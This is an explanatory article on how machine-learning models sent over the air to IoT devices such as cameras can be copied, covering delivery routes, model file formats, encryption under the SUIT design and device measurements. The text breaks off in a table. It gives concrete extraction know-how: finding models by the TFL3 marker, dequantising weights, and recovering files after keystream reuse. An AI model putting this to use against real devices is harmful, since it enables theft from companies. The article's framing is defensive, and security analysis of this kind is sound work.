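# Model theft during over-the-air distribution of AI models to IoT devices

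## How a model reaches a device and where it can be copied

Model theft during over-the-air distribution means copying a trained machine-learning model without the owner's permission, either on its way to a device or after it arrives. An over-the-air (OTA) update delivers new software or a new model to a device over a network, usually a wireless one. The Internet of Things (IoT) is a loose name for connected machines such as cameras, sensors, vehicles and appliances. Companies train models centrally and send a copy to each device because a model on the device answers faster than one in a data centre, keeps working when the connection drops and lets the user's data stay on the device. But the company loses physical control of each copy it sends. A competitor who obtains one saves the cost of training, and an attacker can study it to find inputs that mislead every device running the same model.

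A thief's chances of copying a model depend on where along the delivery route they try and what form the model is in at that point. For example, a security camera might use a 500 KB image classifier to distinguish people from animals and cars.

### From the training server to the camera

After training, the classifier is stored on a server as a description of its layers and about half a million numbers, called weights. An export tool then prepares it for the camera. *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (David, Duke and colleagues, 2020) describes this step for very small devices. The tool removes operations that only training needs and writes the model to a single .tflite file. It normally also quantises the weights, storing each as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number, which shrinks a 2 MB classifier to 500 KB. An employee or intruder with access to the training server can take the full-precision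 original, and perhaps the training data too. Companies run this risk with all their software, and delivery does not add to it.

The company next uploads the file to cloud storage. *TinyMLOps* (2022), an overview of the practical problems of running models on fleets of devices, points out that different processors and memory sizes can require different versions of one model, so there may be several files. Each version is another complete copy to protect. Anyone with the storage credentials can download the classifier, and so can anyone who learns the link if the server doesn't require a login. They get a working model unless the company encrypted the file before uploading it.

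The file often goes from the cloud to an edge server, a computer near the devices that stores and forwards it, such as a gateway or base-station server. Microsoft documents a cache module for its Azure update service that saves bandwidth by keeping update files on a gateway for the devices behind it, which may have no internet access of their own. If the connection from cloud to gateway uses encryption such as TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, someone tapping the line captures only encrypted data. But the gateway decrypts the traffic, stores the file and opens a new connection to the camera, so an administrator or intruder on the gateway can read the model as the company uploaded it.

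The final link to the device can be even less secure. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to machine learning on microcontrollers, found that many such devices cannot spare the memory for TLS and rely on lighter radio protocols such as Bluetooth Low Energy, Zigbee and LoRaWAN. It also describes Minerva, an update system that sends updates unencrypted and checks them only for transmission errors. If a camera received its model through that kind of system, a person with a radio receiver in range could record the whole model without touching the camera.

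The camera then writes the file to flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, and the file stays there until the next update. At this stage, the thief could be the camera's owner. Huckelberry and colleagues list the usual ways into such devices: a serial port that gives a command line on the device, a debugging port through which an inexpensive programming device can read the entire memory, and storage chips that an ordinary SD card reader can copy. Manufacturers can lock these ports, but the survey cites earlier researchers who got through them on products from Amazon, Google, LG, Samsung and Asus.

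To classify a picture, the camera needs the model in a form its processor can use. *TinySeg* (2024) distinguishes the weights, which stay fixed after training, from the activations, the intermediate results that change with every picture. On a microcontroller, the software can read unencrypted weights straight from flash and use working memory (RAM) only for the activations. If the company has encrypted the file in flash, the camera must decrypt it first, which puts a readable copy of the weights in RAM. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, a study of an Android content filter, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) describe how an attacker with privileged access to a running device can use a tool such as Frida to intercept the function that loads the model and save the model as it passes through. The method works equally well on a model that the device downloads each time and never stores.

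### What the file contains

A model file holds a network's weights and its structure, which lists the layers, the mathematical operation each one performs and the settings of that operation. The processor instructions are in a separate program, the inference engine, which reads the file and carries out the operations. Guyomard and colleagues note that the industry relies on a few engines, most of them open source, because writing fast operations for every chip is too much work for each company to repeat.

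Model files are easy to find because common formats have recognizable features. TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT) files have the characters TFL3 starting at the fifth byte. Layer type names in ONNX files begin with "onnx::", and a TorchScript file is a ZIP archive with a predictable set of folders. Guyomard and colleagues used the TFL3 marker to quickly find the model in the downloaded files of SafetyCore, the Android service that detects nudity in pictures. Someone with a 2 MB dump of the camera's flash could run the same search in a moment.

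Loading the file is not much harder. TensorFlow Lite uses a general storage format called FlatBuffers, in which a published schema defines the layout of the data. *MicroFlow* (2024), which presents an alternative engine for small devices, describes how a standard tool takes that schema and generates a working parser automatically. Quantisation does not get in the way either, because the file also carries the two numbers needed to reverse it, a scale *s* and a zero point *z*. An attacker recovers each weight *w* from its stored integer *w*<sub>q</sub> by

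*w* ≈ *s* · (*w*<sub>q</sub> − *z*).

With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 3, a stored 28 becomes 0.02 × (28 − 3) = 0.5, which differs from the original value only by rounding error.

Ordinary firmware is harder for a thief to understand than a model, because it consists of machine instructions for a particular processor and must be reverse-engineered. David and colleagues built their engine as an interpreter, a fixed program that reads the model as data, partly so that companies could update models in the field by replacing one file or one block of memory. They could instead have generated native code from the model, but this scatters weights and layer sizes through the program, and the company must replace the entire executable whenever the model changes. Native code would also save little time. In their measurements on a microcontroller, the interpreter added less than 0.1 per cent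 to the running time of a person-detection model and 3 to 4 per cent to that of a tiny wake-word model.

In practice, the model and firmware are not always separate. Many microcontrollers run no full operating system and hold a single firmware image, so the model has to be sent inside it. *Device management and network connectivity as missing elements in TinyML landscape* (2023) reports a trial in which the developers compiled a retrained model together with the application and sent the result as a firmware update. The model can still be visible inside the firmware, because a common method turns the .tflite file into a block of constant data and compiles it in unchanged, including its marker. Newer systems can update the model separately. Huckelberry and colleagues discuss RIOT-ML, an adaptation of an IoT operating system that can replace the model alone, or even one layer of it.

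Treating models as data also affects their integrity. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) counts eleven model files on Apple's platforms that carry a flag allowing later updates and are designed so that a background process can replace their weights at run time. Without a signature check, legitimate personalisation and tampering leave the same traces in the files.

### Three classes of device

How much protection a camera can support depends on its hardware, which varies enormously. The figures below are for the example devices in Huckelberry and colleagues.

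| Class | Examples | Working memory | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | Three development boards, including the NUCLEO-L4R5ZI | 340 KB to 1 MB | 1 to 2 MB |
| Embedded Linux board | Raspberry Pi 5 | 8 GB | up to 2 TB |
| Phone or vehicle computer | Samsung Galaxy S24 | 8 GB | 512 GB |

The Raspberry Pi 5 is at the top of its class, and many cameras and gateways run Linux in far less memory. For the 500 KB classifier, the important gap is between this class and the smaller boards below it. A phone could hold thousands of decrypted copies of the classifier, but on the NUCLEO board, which has 640 KB of working memory, one full copy would leave 140 KB for everything else the camera does. A full copy would not fit on the smallest board in the survey.

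### Encryption, signatures and enclaves

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble a file and to restore it. It is fast, and AES, the standard method, runs well even on microcontrollers, but it is difficult to get the key to the camera without anyone else seeing it. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. The camera keeps a private key and gives out the matching public key. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt the result. Public-key methods are slow, so a company would normally encrypt the classifier under a symmetric content key and send each camera that short key wrapped, meaning encrypted under a key the camera holds.

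A digital signature also uses a key pair. The company signs the file with its private key, and every camera checks the signature with the public one. A valid signature shows that the file came from the company and that nobody has altered it since. Signing the file does not make the model any harder to read.

The model's protection depends on what the encryption covers. Transport encryption, such as TLS, protects data only on the connection between two machines, and for the camera that connection may end at the gateway. Payload encryption protects the model file itself, so the file stays unreadable in cloud storage and on every server it passes through.

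The camera eventually has to decrypt the model. It can do this in a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of the processor that the ordinary operating system cannot read. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) consider the enclave most useful for checking a device before it receives the model or the key. The device first sends an attestation, a statement signed by its hardware about the software it is running, and receives either one only if that software is on the approved list. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) shows that in a design of this type, an attacker can still take the model file when ordinary software on the device receives it from the distributor or copies it into the enclave. The file is encrypted at both steps, and the key that opens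 it exists only inside the enclave.

### The network attacker and the device-holding attacker

A network attacker can read or alter traffic but does not hold the device. A device-holding attacker owns, has captured or has taken control of a device that legitimately receives the model. Defences against one type of attacker can be completely ineffective against the other.

*Threat Modeling for Enhancing Security of IoT Audio Classification Devices* (2025) proposes a design for microphones that would also suit the camera. The server signs each new model, the device verifies the signature before installing it, and TLS 1.3 protects the transfer. These measures prevent a network attacker from reading the model or replacing it with a false one. An attacker who buys the camera can still copy the model, even when both measures work as intended. The camera downloads the classifier over TLS, verifies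 its signature and writes it to flash, and the attacker then reads it out through the debugging port. Preventing this requires a further measure, such as a locked port or payload encryption with a key the owner cannot extract.

An intruder on the edge server counts as a network attacker under this definition, but is unusually well placed because TLS offers no protection there, though payload encryption does. A device-holding attacker does not need to be near the device. Oesch and colleagues describe the 2021 breach of the camera company Verkada, in which hackers gained access to 150,000 live customer cameras after the company had neglected basic measures such as unique, complex passwords. The losses they list include audio recordings and WiFi credentials but no models, so the case is evidence of how far remote access to a fleet can reach, not of model theft.

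The Oak Ridge paper divides attackers more finely, into four profiles.

| Profile | What the attacker can do | What that means for the camera |
|---|---|---|
| A1, query access | Choose inputs and observe the normal outputs | Hold up pictures and note the answers |
| A2, software control | Control an application, driver or operating system outside the enclave | Read the model from flash or RAM unless an enclave protects it |
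| A3, device capture | Read storage, use debugging ports, measure power use or radio emissions, attempt limited fault injection | Dump the flash, or try to infer keys and weights from the measurements |
| A4, laboratory access | Also open the chip's packaging and probe its circuits | Go after keys inside the chip |

Oesch and colleagues warn against reading the four attacker profiles as successive levels of capability. Software alone can trigger some hardware faults, and physical possession of a camera does not automatically give control of its enclave. They also want anyone claiming security to state the attacker's budget: the number of queries or measurements, the time and equipment, and how many devices the attacker has captured. All four profiles start at the device, so they exclude an attacker who only eavesdrops on the download. Oesch and colleagues treat supply-chain compromise and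 the theft of signing keys as separate scenarios.

An attacker with profile A1 can copy a model's behavior without obtaining its file. *TinyMLOps* separates direct stealing, in which the thief gets the exact weights, from indirect stealing, in which the thief feeds the model many inputs, records its predictions and trains a new model to reproduce them. The imitation may have a different structure and weights, yet cost a fraction of the original to train. Encrypting the delivery does not prevent this. Moving the model onto a device makes it easier, because a cloud service might notice thousands of requests from one customer, but nobody monitors how many pictures an owner feeds to their own camera.

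An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. A readable copy of the model file gives white-box access. A working enclave limits an attacker who holds the device to black-box access. Encrypted or locked copies fall between these cases, and for them Oesch and colleagues distinguish copying the protected model, recovering usable weights from it, and continuing to query it. A scheme that makes the copied file useless on other hardware may still let an attacker recover the weights or keep querying the model.

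### Where the surveys place delivery

Interception during delivery is easy to overlook in the research literature, partly because of how surveys classify attacks. *SoK*, a survey by Nayan, Guo and colleagues for the USENIX Security conference (2024), uses four categories. App-based attacks extract model files from application packages, device-based attacks read the device's memory, and model-based attacks query the model. The fourth category, communication-based attacks, covers traffic between memory regions and hardware components inside a single device, along with signals such as power use and electromagnetic emissions. Despite its name, it does not include network traffic, so a recording of the camera's download fits none of the four.

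*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 17 studies on attacks and 44 on defences, also has no category for model theft during delivery. It sorts attacks into physical, intellectual-property, adversarial, data-privacy, integrity and availability attacks. Model theft falls under intellectual property, which the review describes in terms of reverse engineering and files already on the device. One of the defences, a framework called TCFDL, deals with data in transit. Intermediate servers either decrypt and re-encrypt TLS traffic only inside an enclave, or re-encrypt it without decrypting it first. But the review lists TCFDL as protection for input data and the correctness of results, not for models on their way to a device. The missing category is weak evidence that researchers have ignored the problem, because the review was limited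 to models running on devices and used no search terms for updates or delivery.

Huckelberry and colleagues are the exception in giving "model update attacks" their own category, which includes passive eavesdropping on unencrypted updates. They score it 7.5 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, against 4.6 for reading a model out of a captured device's memory. The update score is higher partly because an attacker could also use an unprotected update channel for other attacks, such as installing a false model or disabling the device, and because the scale rates attacks over a network above those that need physical contact. The scores measure how severe a successful attack would be and don't indicate how often anyone has tried one.

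## What encryption guarantees on paper

A specification establishes who could read a model if every party followed it and kept its keys secret. The cryptography is rarely the weak point. Nobody has published a practical way to recover a file encrypted with AES under a random key, so an eavesdropper who has only the encrypted file learns little beyond its size. Which machines hold the key matters more, because each of them can read the model.

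### Where each kind of encryption ends

Besides transport and payload encryption, there is link encryption, which protects a single radio link. The table shows who could still read the camera's classifier if the company used only one of the three.

| Encryption | Where it begins and ends | Who can still read the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi | Access point to camera | Whoever controls the access point or any server before it |
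| LoRaWAN | Application server to device | Whoever controls the application server |
| TLS or DTLS | One end of a connection to the other | Whoever controls a server where a connection ends, such as a gateway |
| Payload encryption | The party that encrypts the file to the device | That party, and anyone who obtains the device's key |

Wi-Fi encrypts each radio frame between the camera and its access point. The access point decrypts the frame before passing it on, so the encryption protects against a neighbour with an antenna but not against anyone further up the route. In the home version of WPA2, a widely used Wi-Fi security standard, a neighbour who knows the password and records the camera joining the network can work out its session key and decrypt its traffic. The newer WPA3 prevents this with a different key exchange.

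LoRaWAN, a long-range radio system for sensors that send little data, encrypts messages all the way between a device and an application server with an AES key the two share. The radio gateways that forward the messages cannot read them. To send one update to many devices at once, however, the server gives them all the same key, which an attacker can take from any one of them. LoRaWAN is also poorly suited to sending a 500 KB model, because each message carries at most 242 bytes and the transfer would take more than 2,000 messages.

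TLS 1.3 works over any of these radios. The camera and the server each generate a temporary key pair, exchange the public halves and compute the same secret from them, a procedure called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. The server also signs the exchange with its certificate's private key, which stops an attacker from posing as the server. Both sides derive symmetric keys from the secret, use them for the session and then delete them. A thief who records the session and later steals the server's private key still can't decrypt the recording, a property called forward secrecy. TLS 1.3 also lets a device skip Diffie–Hellman and rely on a key installed in advance, which saves computation on a small device but gives up forward secrecy.

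DTLS provides protection similar to that of TLS for protocols that send separate packets and tolerate losses, such as CoAP, a lightweight counterpart of HTTP. Huckelberry and colleagues write that microcontrollers running machine learning cannot implement protocols like TLS. That claim is too strong as a general rule. *Threat Modeling for Enhancing Security of IoT Audio Classification Devices* cites a version of DTLS 1.3 adapted for audio devices with few resources.

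Both protocols leave the model readable wherever a connection ends, such as at the caching gateway described earlier. The audio design uses TLS 1.3 with certificates on both sides, yet its threat analysis lists model weights among the data that could leak from a compromised server. The company could keep the model from the gateway by running a single TLS connection through it from the cloud to each camera. The gateway would carry only encrypted traffic, but it could no longer cache the file, so each camera would have to download its own copy.

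Moran (2021), in *IoT Firmware Update Architecture*, concludes that an update suitable for broadcast cannot rely on link, network or transport security, and that the update itself must be protected. The same applies to updates sent through commercial content-delivery networks, which keep copies of files on servers that the company sending the update does not run.

### A model update under SUIT

The most detailed public design for protecting the update itself is SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards and other technical documents as numbered RFCs. RFC 9019 describes Moran's architecture. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things* (RFC 9124, 2022) lists threats and the requirements for countering them. Both RFCs are informational documents, not standards.

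*A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines the manifest, a small file that describes what an update contains, where a device can find it and how to install it. *Encrypted Payloads in SUIT Manifests* (Tschofenig, Housley and colleagues, 2025) adds encryption and lists machine-learning models among the files the encryption is meant for.

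Neither document had become an RFC by August 2026. The IESG, the IETF's steering group, had approved the manifest format and had approved the encryption document as a Proposed Standard. But the IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* page listed both in the publication queue, waiting for other documents that they cite. A company can build on the drafts now, and the open-source operating system RIOT includes an implementation of SUIT's signed updates.

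Moran's SUIT architecture requires every deployment to protect the authenticity and integrity of its updates but makes confidentiality optional. The IETF's information model requires the manifest format to support encrypted files, but this requirement applies to the format's designers, not the companies that use it. A company can therefore follow the architecture and still send its model unencrypted.

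Signing an update does little to keep it secret. In *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices*, Banegas, Zandberg and colleagues (2021) measured a signed update that contained 419 bytes of metadata, a 64-byte signature and 52,485 bytes of firmware. The signature covers the metadata, which includes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit. But anyone who intercepts the transfer can read all 52,485 bytes of firmware and use the signature to confirm that the copy is genuine.

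With encryption, the company or a distributor working for it would prepare the 500 KB classifier as follows:

1. Generate a random 128-bit content key for this version of the model.
2. Encrypt the model file under the content key.
3. Wrap the content key for each camera, using a key that only that camera can use or reproduce.
4. Write a manifest containing the file's location, its hash, the type of device it is for, a sequence number and the wrapped key.
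5. Sign the manifest and place it on a server with the encrypted file.

Tschofenig and colleagues allow two methods for the third step. In the simpler one, the company and the camera already share a secret wrapping key, installed at the factory or during setup, and the company uses it to encrypt the content key with an algorithm called AES Key Wrap. In the other, the camera has a key pair. The company creates a temporary key pair and derives a wrapping key from the temporary private key and the camera's public key. The camera derives the same wrapping key from its own private key and the temporary public key, which travels in the manifest. With the second method, the company does not have to keep a secret for every camera.

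The camera then follows the five steps that Moran and colleagues set out for any update:

1. Verify the signature on the manifest.
2. Check that the update is for this type of device and is not older than the installed version.
3. Download the encrypted file.
4. Install it, which here means unwrapping the content key, decrypting the model and writing it to storage.
5. Compute the hash of the result and compare it with the one in the manifest.

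The file stays encrypted until step four, so the camera doesn't need to fetch it over TLS. Tschofenig and colleagues permit plain HTTP for this reason. A gateway can also safely cache the encrypted file for every camera behind it.

The camera's hardware determines what it stores after step four. Tschofenig and colleagues want the encryption to protect files in storage as well as in transit, but they acknowledge that many small devices cannot decrypt flash memory as they read it. Such a device may have to keep an unencrypted copy in the flash inside its processor chip. Some devices also swap the new firmware with the old during an update so that they can go back if it fails. The swap may move the old version to a separate flash chip that is easier to attack, so the device may need to encrypt that version again first. Tschofenig and colleagues discuss this only for firmware images, but it also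 affects a model that the company has compiled into the firmware.

Payload encryption also leaves at least one server able to read the model. A developer often doesn't know which individual devices will receive an update, so SUIT gives the job of wrapping keys to a distribution system, which does. There are two ways to arrange this:

- The distributor adds the wrapped keys to the developer's manifest and signs it again. This gives the distributor the power to sign any code for the devices, and because distributors normally work online, the signing key is within reach of an intruder. Tschofenig and colleagues call this the current standard practice.
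- The distributor puts the wrapped keys in a second manifest that refers to the developer's original. An intruder at the distributor then cannot get the devices to accept altered software, but each device has to process an extra manifest and check an extra signature. Tschofenig and colleagues recommend this option.

The choice hardly affects the risk of theft, though it matters a great deal for integrity. The distributor must have the content key to wrap it, so an intruder who takes over the distributor can decrypt the model under either arrangement. Encryption still lets the company protect one well-guarded system instead of every cache and gateway on the route. Some companies also pay outside specialists to check their software for known vulnerabilities. The specialists cannot analyse an encrypted file, so the company must give them either a readable copy or a key, and the model could then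 leak from them too.

### Sending one model to 100,000 cameras

Suppose the company has 100,000 cameras. If it encrypts the 500 KB classifier separately for each one, it has to produce and store

100,000 × 500 KB = 50 GB.

If it encrypts the classifier once and wraps the content key for each camera, it has one 500 KB file and

100,000 × 24 bytes = 2.4 MB

of wrapped keys. A 128-bit key is 16 bytes long, and AES Key Wrap adds 8 bytes that let the camera detect a damaged or altered key. In practice each camera also needs key identifiers and other labels. In the examples by Tschofenig and colleagues, the complete encryption data for one device takes 62 bytes with a shared wrapping key and 140 bytes with a key pair, which would come to 6.2 MB or 14 MB for the fleet.

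The shared file reduces the company's work and storage, but each camera still has to receive 500 KB, so the traffic is about 50 GB if all 100,000 download it directly from the cloud. Traffic falls only when gateways cache the file or a transmitter broadcasts it. The company should also avoid putting all the wrapped keys in one manifest, because it would be about five times the size of the model and too large for the NUCLEO board's 2 MB of flash. It can instead send each camera a small manifest with its own wrapped key.

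The disadvantage is that every camera has the same content key. An attacker who extracts it from one camera can publish its 16 bytes, and anyone who recorded the broadcast or copied the file from a gateway can then decrypt the model. If each camera had its own content key, the published key would decrypt only the file sent to the compromised camera.

Encrypting the file separately for each camera helps less than it first appears to, because all 100,000 files contain the same classifier and an attacker who has broken into one camera can publish it. Separate encryption helps more if the copies differ, for example because the company has hidden a different mark in each one to trace leaks. For an identical model, the shared file is a reasonable choice. Tschofenig and colleagues recommend a shared file when the payload is common to many devices and separate encryption when it is specific to one.

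They do strongly discourage giving every camera the same wrapping key. A content key normally decrypts one version of the model, but a shared wrapping key decrypts every content key the company sends. An attacker who extracted it from one camera could decrypt every past update they had recorded and every future one, without attacking another camera. They could also encrypt files that the whole fleet could decrypt, although a camera that checks signatures would still refuse to install them.

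Even with individual wrapping keys, a thief who records three years of updates to one camera and then extracts its long-term key can unwrap the content key for each recorded version and decrypt them all. The key-pair method has the same weakness, because only the sender's key is temporary and the camera's private key stays the same. TLS 1.3 with Diffie–Hellman avoids this weakness because both sides delete their temporary keys. A company that uses TLS as well as payload encryption therefore gains some protection against an eavesdropper who later captures a camera, but none against someone who copied the encrypted files from the gateway.

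Tschofenig and colleagues also suggest separate long-term keys for different types of payload, such as firmware and configuration data. If a company did the same for models, an attacker who learned the key for configuration data could not use it to decrypt the classifier.

### Reused keys and altered files

AES encrypts a single block of 16 bytes. To encrypt a longer file, counter mode (AES-CTR) uses AES to turn the key and a series of counter values into a stream of random-looking bytes, called a keystream. It then combines the keystream with the file using XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The counter's starting value, called a nonce or initialisation vector, need not be secret, but the sender must never use it twice with the same key.

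Suppose the company encrypts two versions of the classifier, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, with the same key and nonce. Both get the same keystream *s*, so the ciphertexts are

*c*<sub>1</sub> = *m*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *s* and *c*<sub>2</sub> = *m*<sub>2</sub> ⊕ *s*,

where ⊕ stands for XOR. An eavesdropper who combines the two ciphertexts gets

*c*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *c*<sub>2</sub> = *m*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *m*<sub>2</sub>,

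because the keystream cancels out. If a weight changes from 28 to 30, its bits change from 00011100 to 00011110, and the eavesdropper sees 00000010 at that position without knowing the key.

Model files are particularly vulnerable to keystream reuse. When a company retrains a model without changing its structure, most weights stay at the same position in the file, so the two versions line up byte for byte. An attacker can XOR the two ciphertexts, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>, and identify unchanged layers by the long runs of zeros. An attacker who already has the old version, *m*<sub>1</sub>, perhaps from the flash of an unprotected camera, can recover the new one completely by computing *c*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *c*<sub>2</sub> ⊕ *m*<sub>1</sub>. Even without the old version, the attacker can use predictable bytes such as the TFL3 marker to work out the keystream at those positions.

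A company could easily make this mistake. In the scheme Tschofenig and colleagues describe for firmware in flash memory, the counter values depend on where each piece of the file will be stored, so two updates for the same location use the same values. Slightly different nonces can also produce overlapping keystreams, because the counter rises by one for every 16 bytes. A 500 KB file uses 31,250 values, so the keystreams of two such files overlap if their nonces are closer together than that. Tschofenig and colleagues avoid both problems by requiring a new random content key for every file.

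Counter mode also does not stop an attacker from changing the file. If the attacker flips one bit of the ciphertext, the same bit flips in the decrypted model. For example, flipping the top bit of a weight stored as 28 turns it into −100. With the scale of 0.02 and zero point of 3 used earlier, the weight changes from 0.5 to −2.06. The attacker only needs to know roughly where the weights are in the file and can do this without reading the model.

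Authenticated encryption prevents such changes. The most common form, AES-GCM, encrypts in counter mode and computes a tag from the ciphertext and the key. The camera recomputes the tag and rejects the file if it does not match. In the examples by Tschofenig and colleagues, a 30-byte message stays the same size under AES-CTR but grows to 46 bytes under AES-GCM because of the 16-byte tag, a negligible addition to a 500 KB model. AES-GCM also needs a new nonce for each file. Reusing one leaks the difference between two files, as it does with AES-CTR, and can also let an attacker forge tags.

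SUIT still allows AES-CTR for firmware, because a device can decrypt the file in sections and resume after a power cut without storing a tag for each section. The manifest must then contain a hash of the file, and Tschofenig and colleagues recommend checking this hash before decryption. The check prevents an attacker from learning about the contents by sending many altered files and observing how the device reacts to each one. It also saves a battery-powered device the energy of decrypting and storing a false file. The device must also reject a manifest that names an algorithm it doesn't expect, or an attacker could try to switch it from authenticated encryption to a weaker method.

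### If someone breaks today's key exchange later

An eavesdropper can record an encrypted model today and keep it until a way to decrypt it appears. The most widely discussed possibility is a large enough quantum computer, which could solve the discrete logarithm problem efficiently with Shor's algorithm. Diffie–Hellman key exchange on elliptic curves, the usual form in TLS and the one in the SUIT examples, depends on that problem being hard to solve.

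According to Banegas and colleagues, a break in a given year would not undermine signatures from before that year, because a camera that checked an update in 2026 has already accepted or rejected it. Only later signatures would become unreliable, so a company could replace its signature scheme shortly before the break and lose nothing. Replacing the encryption scheme then would not protect an update that had already been recorded, because the recording contains the public keys, the wrapped content key and the ciphertext, and the company cannot take it back.

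Shor's algorithm would help the thief against only one of the two SUIT methods. If the company uses a key pair, the thief could compute the private key from the public one, derive the wrapping key and decrypt the model. The recording contains no public-key exchange to break if the company instead wraps the content key under a secret it already shares with the camera.

The audio design addresses the risk by combining TLS's ordinary key exchange with Kyber, a newer method designed to resist quantum computers. The session keys depend on both, so a thief would have to break both to read the recording. The paper presents this as a plan for a future prototype and reports no measurements.

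How much this matters depends on how long the model stays valuable. A classifier that the company replaces every few months will probably be worth little to a competitor in fifteen years. The risk is greater for a model that could reveal sensitive training data, or for one in industrial equipment that stays in service for decades, where an old copy may still help an attacker.

### What the rules require

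ETSI EN 303 645, the main European standard for consumer devices, has stricter requirements for the authenticity of updates than for their confidentiality. A device must verify the authenticity and integrity of any update it receives over a network. It must also communicate securely using good current cryptography, but the specific provisions on confidentiality cover personal data and security secrets such as keys and passwords, which normally don't include a company's classifier. A manufacturer that delivers signed models over TLS could therefore meet the standard even if every gateway keeps a readable copy.

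The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is legally binding and covers most products with software that can connect to a network or another device. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most other obligations apply from 11 December 2027, generally to products that reach the market after that date. The act largely excludes cars because they have their own EU rules.

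The act requires manufacturers to distribute updates securely and to protect the confidentiality of data that a product stores, transmits or processes, for example by encrypting it. This covers "personal or other" data, which is broad enough to include a model. But the details depend on the manufacturer's assessment of the product's security risks, and the act does not explicitly require payload encryption. A manufacturer might conclude that TLS is enough, especially if it sees a stolen model as its own commercial loss rather than a danger to customers. That conclusion would be harder to defend for a camera whose stolen model could help an intruder avoid detection.

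Only an examination of a particular camera, not the law or the specifications, can show whether its manufacturer reuses a content key, skips the certificate check or sends the model without encryption. Tschofenig and colleagues report that distributors usually follow the less secure signing arrangement. They also leave physical attacks on the device outside their specification, although the scheme depends on the camera keeping its key secret. An attacker who extracts that key can decrypt the AES-encrypted model just as the camera does.

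## What measurements of deployed devices and apps have found

Researchers have tested well over a hundred household devices to see whether they check certificates and encrypt their traffic. They were not looking for AI models, so their results show how well a device's connection would protect a model during delivery, but not whether any company sent one that way. The researchers who did count models examined phone apps, which they can download and unpack by the thousand.

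### Devices that accept a false certificate

TLS keeps the camera's download secret only if the camera checks the server's certificate. If it skips the check, someone who controls the Wi-Fi router can pose as the company's server, decrypt the traffic and pass it on so that nothing seems wrong.

Paracha, Dubois and colleagues (2021), in *IoTLS*, tried this on 32 household devices, mostly in March 2021. They switched each device off and on with a smart plug, because devices contact their servers when they start, and answered with three kinds of false certificate:

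- a certificate the researchers had signed themselves;
- a genuine certificate for the wrong website, one the researchers controlled;
- a certificate they had issued using that genuine one, which gave them no right to issue others.

Eleven of the 32 devices accepted at least one of the three invalid certificates. Seven accepted all three, including three of the four cameras and video doorbells tested. Those three devices did so for every server they contacted. The remaining four were Amazon devices that accepted only the certificate for the wrong website, each for just one of the 8 to 21 servers it contacted. A model sent from any of the other servers would have been safe from these attacks.

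The researchers reported the faults to the manufacturers, but only one confirmed a fix. Two others did not consider the problem serious because the exposed information was not sensitive. A manufacturer that considers only its customers' personal data sensitive could also dismiss a fault in a connection that carries its own model.

Paracha and colleagues also recorded the ordinary traffic of 40 devices between January 2018 and March 2020. Thirty-four offered insecure encryption algorithms, but only two ever made a connection with them, because the servers usually chose better ones. The servers often did not choose forward secrecy, which protects recorded downloads if a thief later steals the server's key. Although 33 devices supported it, 22 made most of their connections without it.

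*IoTLS 2.0* (2026) repeated the analysis on 22 comparable devices. The share that supported outdated versions of TLS had fallen from 45 per cent to 9.1 per cent (two devices). Nineteen of the 22 still accepted weak algorithms, though the earlier recordings suggest that few would use them unless an attacker interfered with the connection.

Many newer devices still fail to check certificates. In *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2025) recorded traffic from 77 devices popular in China, 29 of them cameras, between March 2024 and June 2025. They replaced the certificates when 40 devices reconnected to 106 servers, and 23 of the devices kept communicating normally with at least one server. The decrypted traffic included device logs and a field called "device_sk", which the researchers suspect is related to the device's secret key. If a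 company used such a key to wrap its content keys, an eavesdropper who intercepted the device key could also decrypt the payload.

In a much smaller test of devices on sale in 2025, Mandalari's *Still Smart, Still Insecure* found that a smart plug, a light bulb and a Google Chromecast accepted forged certificates, while three other bulbs rejected them.

These results do not show that devices are getting worse. Jin and colleagues compare their 23 of 40 devices with the 11 of 32 in the 2021 study, but the earlier researchers tried more kinds of false certificate. If only certificates from an untrusted issuer count, the figures are 23 of 40 and 7 of 32. The devices also came from different markets, and neither team chose them at random.

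Test results from one device are hard to generalise to untested devices. Paracha and colleagues found signs that products from the same manufacturer share TLS software, so a fault in one camera may affect others in the range. But in *Behind the Scenes*, Dong, Shu and colleagues (2023) found that manufacturers widely use customised TLS software that matches no known version, so results for one brand may not apply to another.

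### How devices fetch updates

Restarting a device does not always trigger an update, and the update may come from a server that the certificate tests never reached. Usman, Süren and Asplund (2026) therefore recorded the traffic of devices as they updated. They concluded in *SUIT* (unrelated to the IETF design of the same name) that a substantial share of update traffic is unencrypted.

Their project page, *Security of Update-related IoT Traffic Evaluation*, describes a test of ten devices, six of them cameras. The researchers tried to update each device and recorded the packets on a small computer that acted as the Wi-Fi access point. All ten devices used TLS, and eight, including four cameras, also used plain HTTP. Only six updates were completed, because three devices were already up to date and one download failed. The counts don't show whether the HTTP traffic carried firmware or something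 minor, such as a connection test. Even if it did carry firmware, the manufacturer might have encrypted the file itself.

Usman and colleagues also searched older recordings of 81 devices in the United States and Britain for the words "software", "firmware", "update" and "download". They found 6,315 matching traffic flows:

| Encryption | Flows | Share |
|---|---|---|
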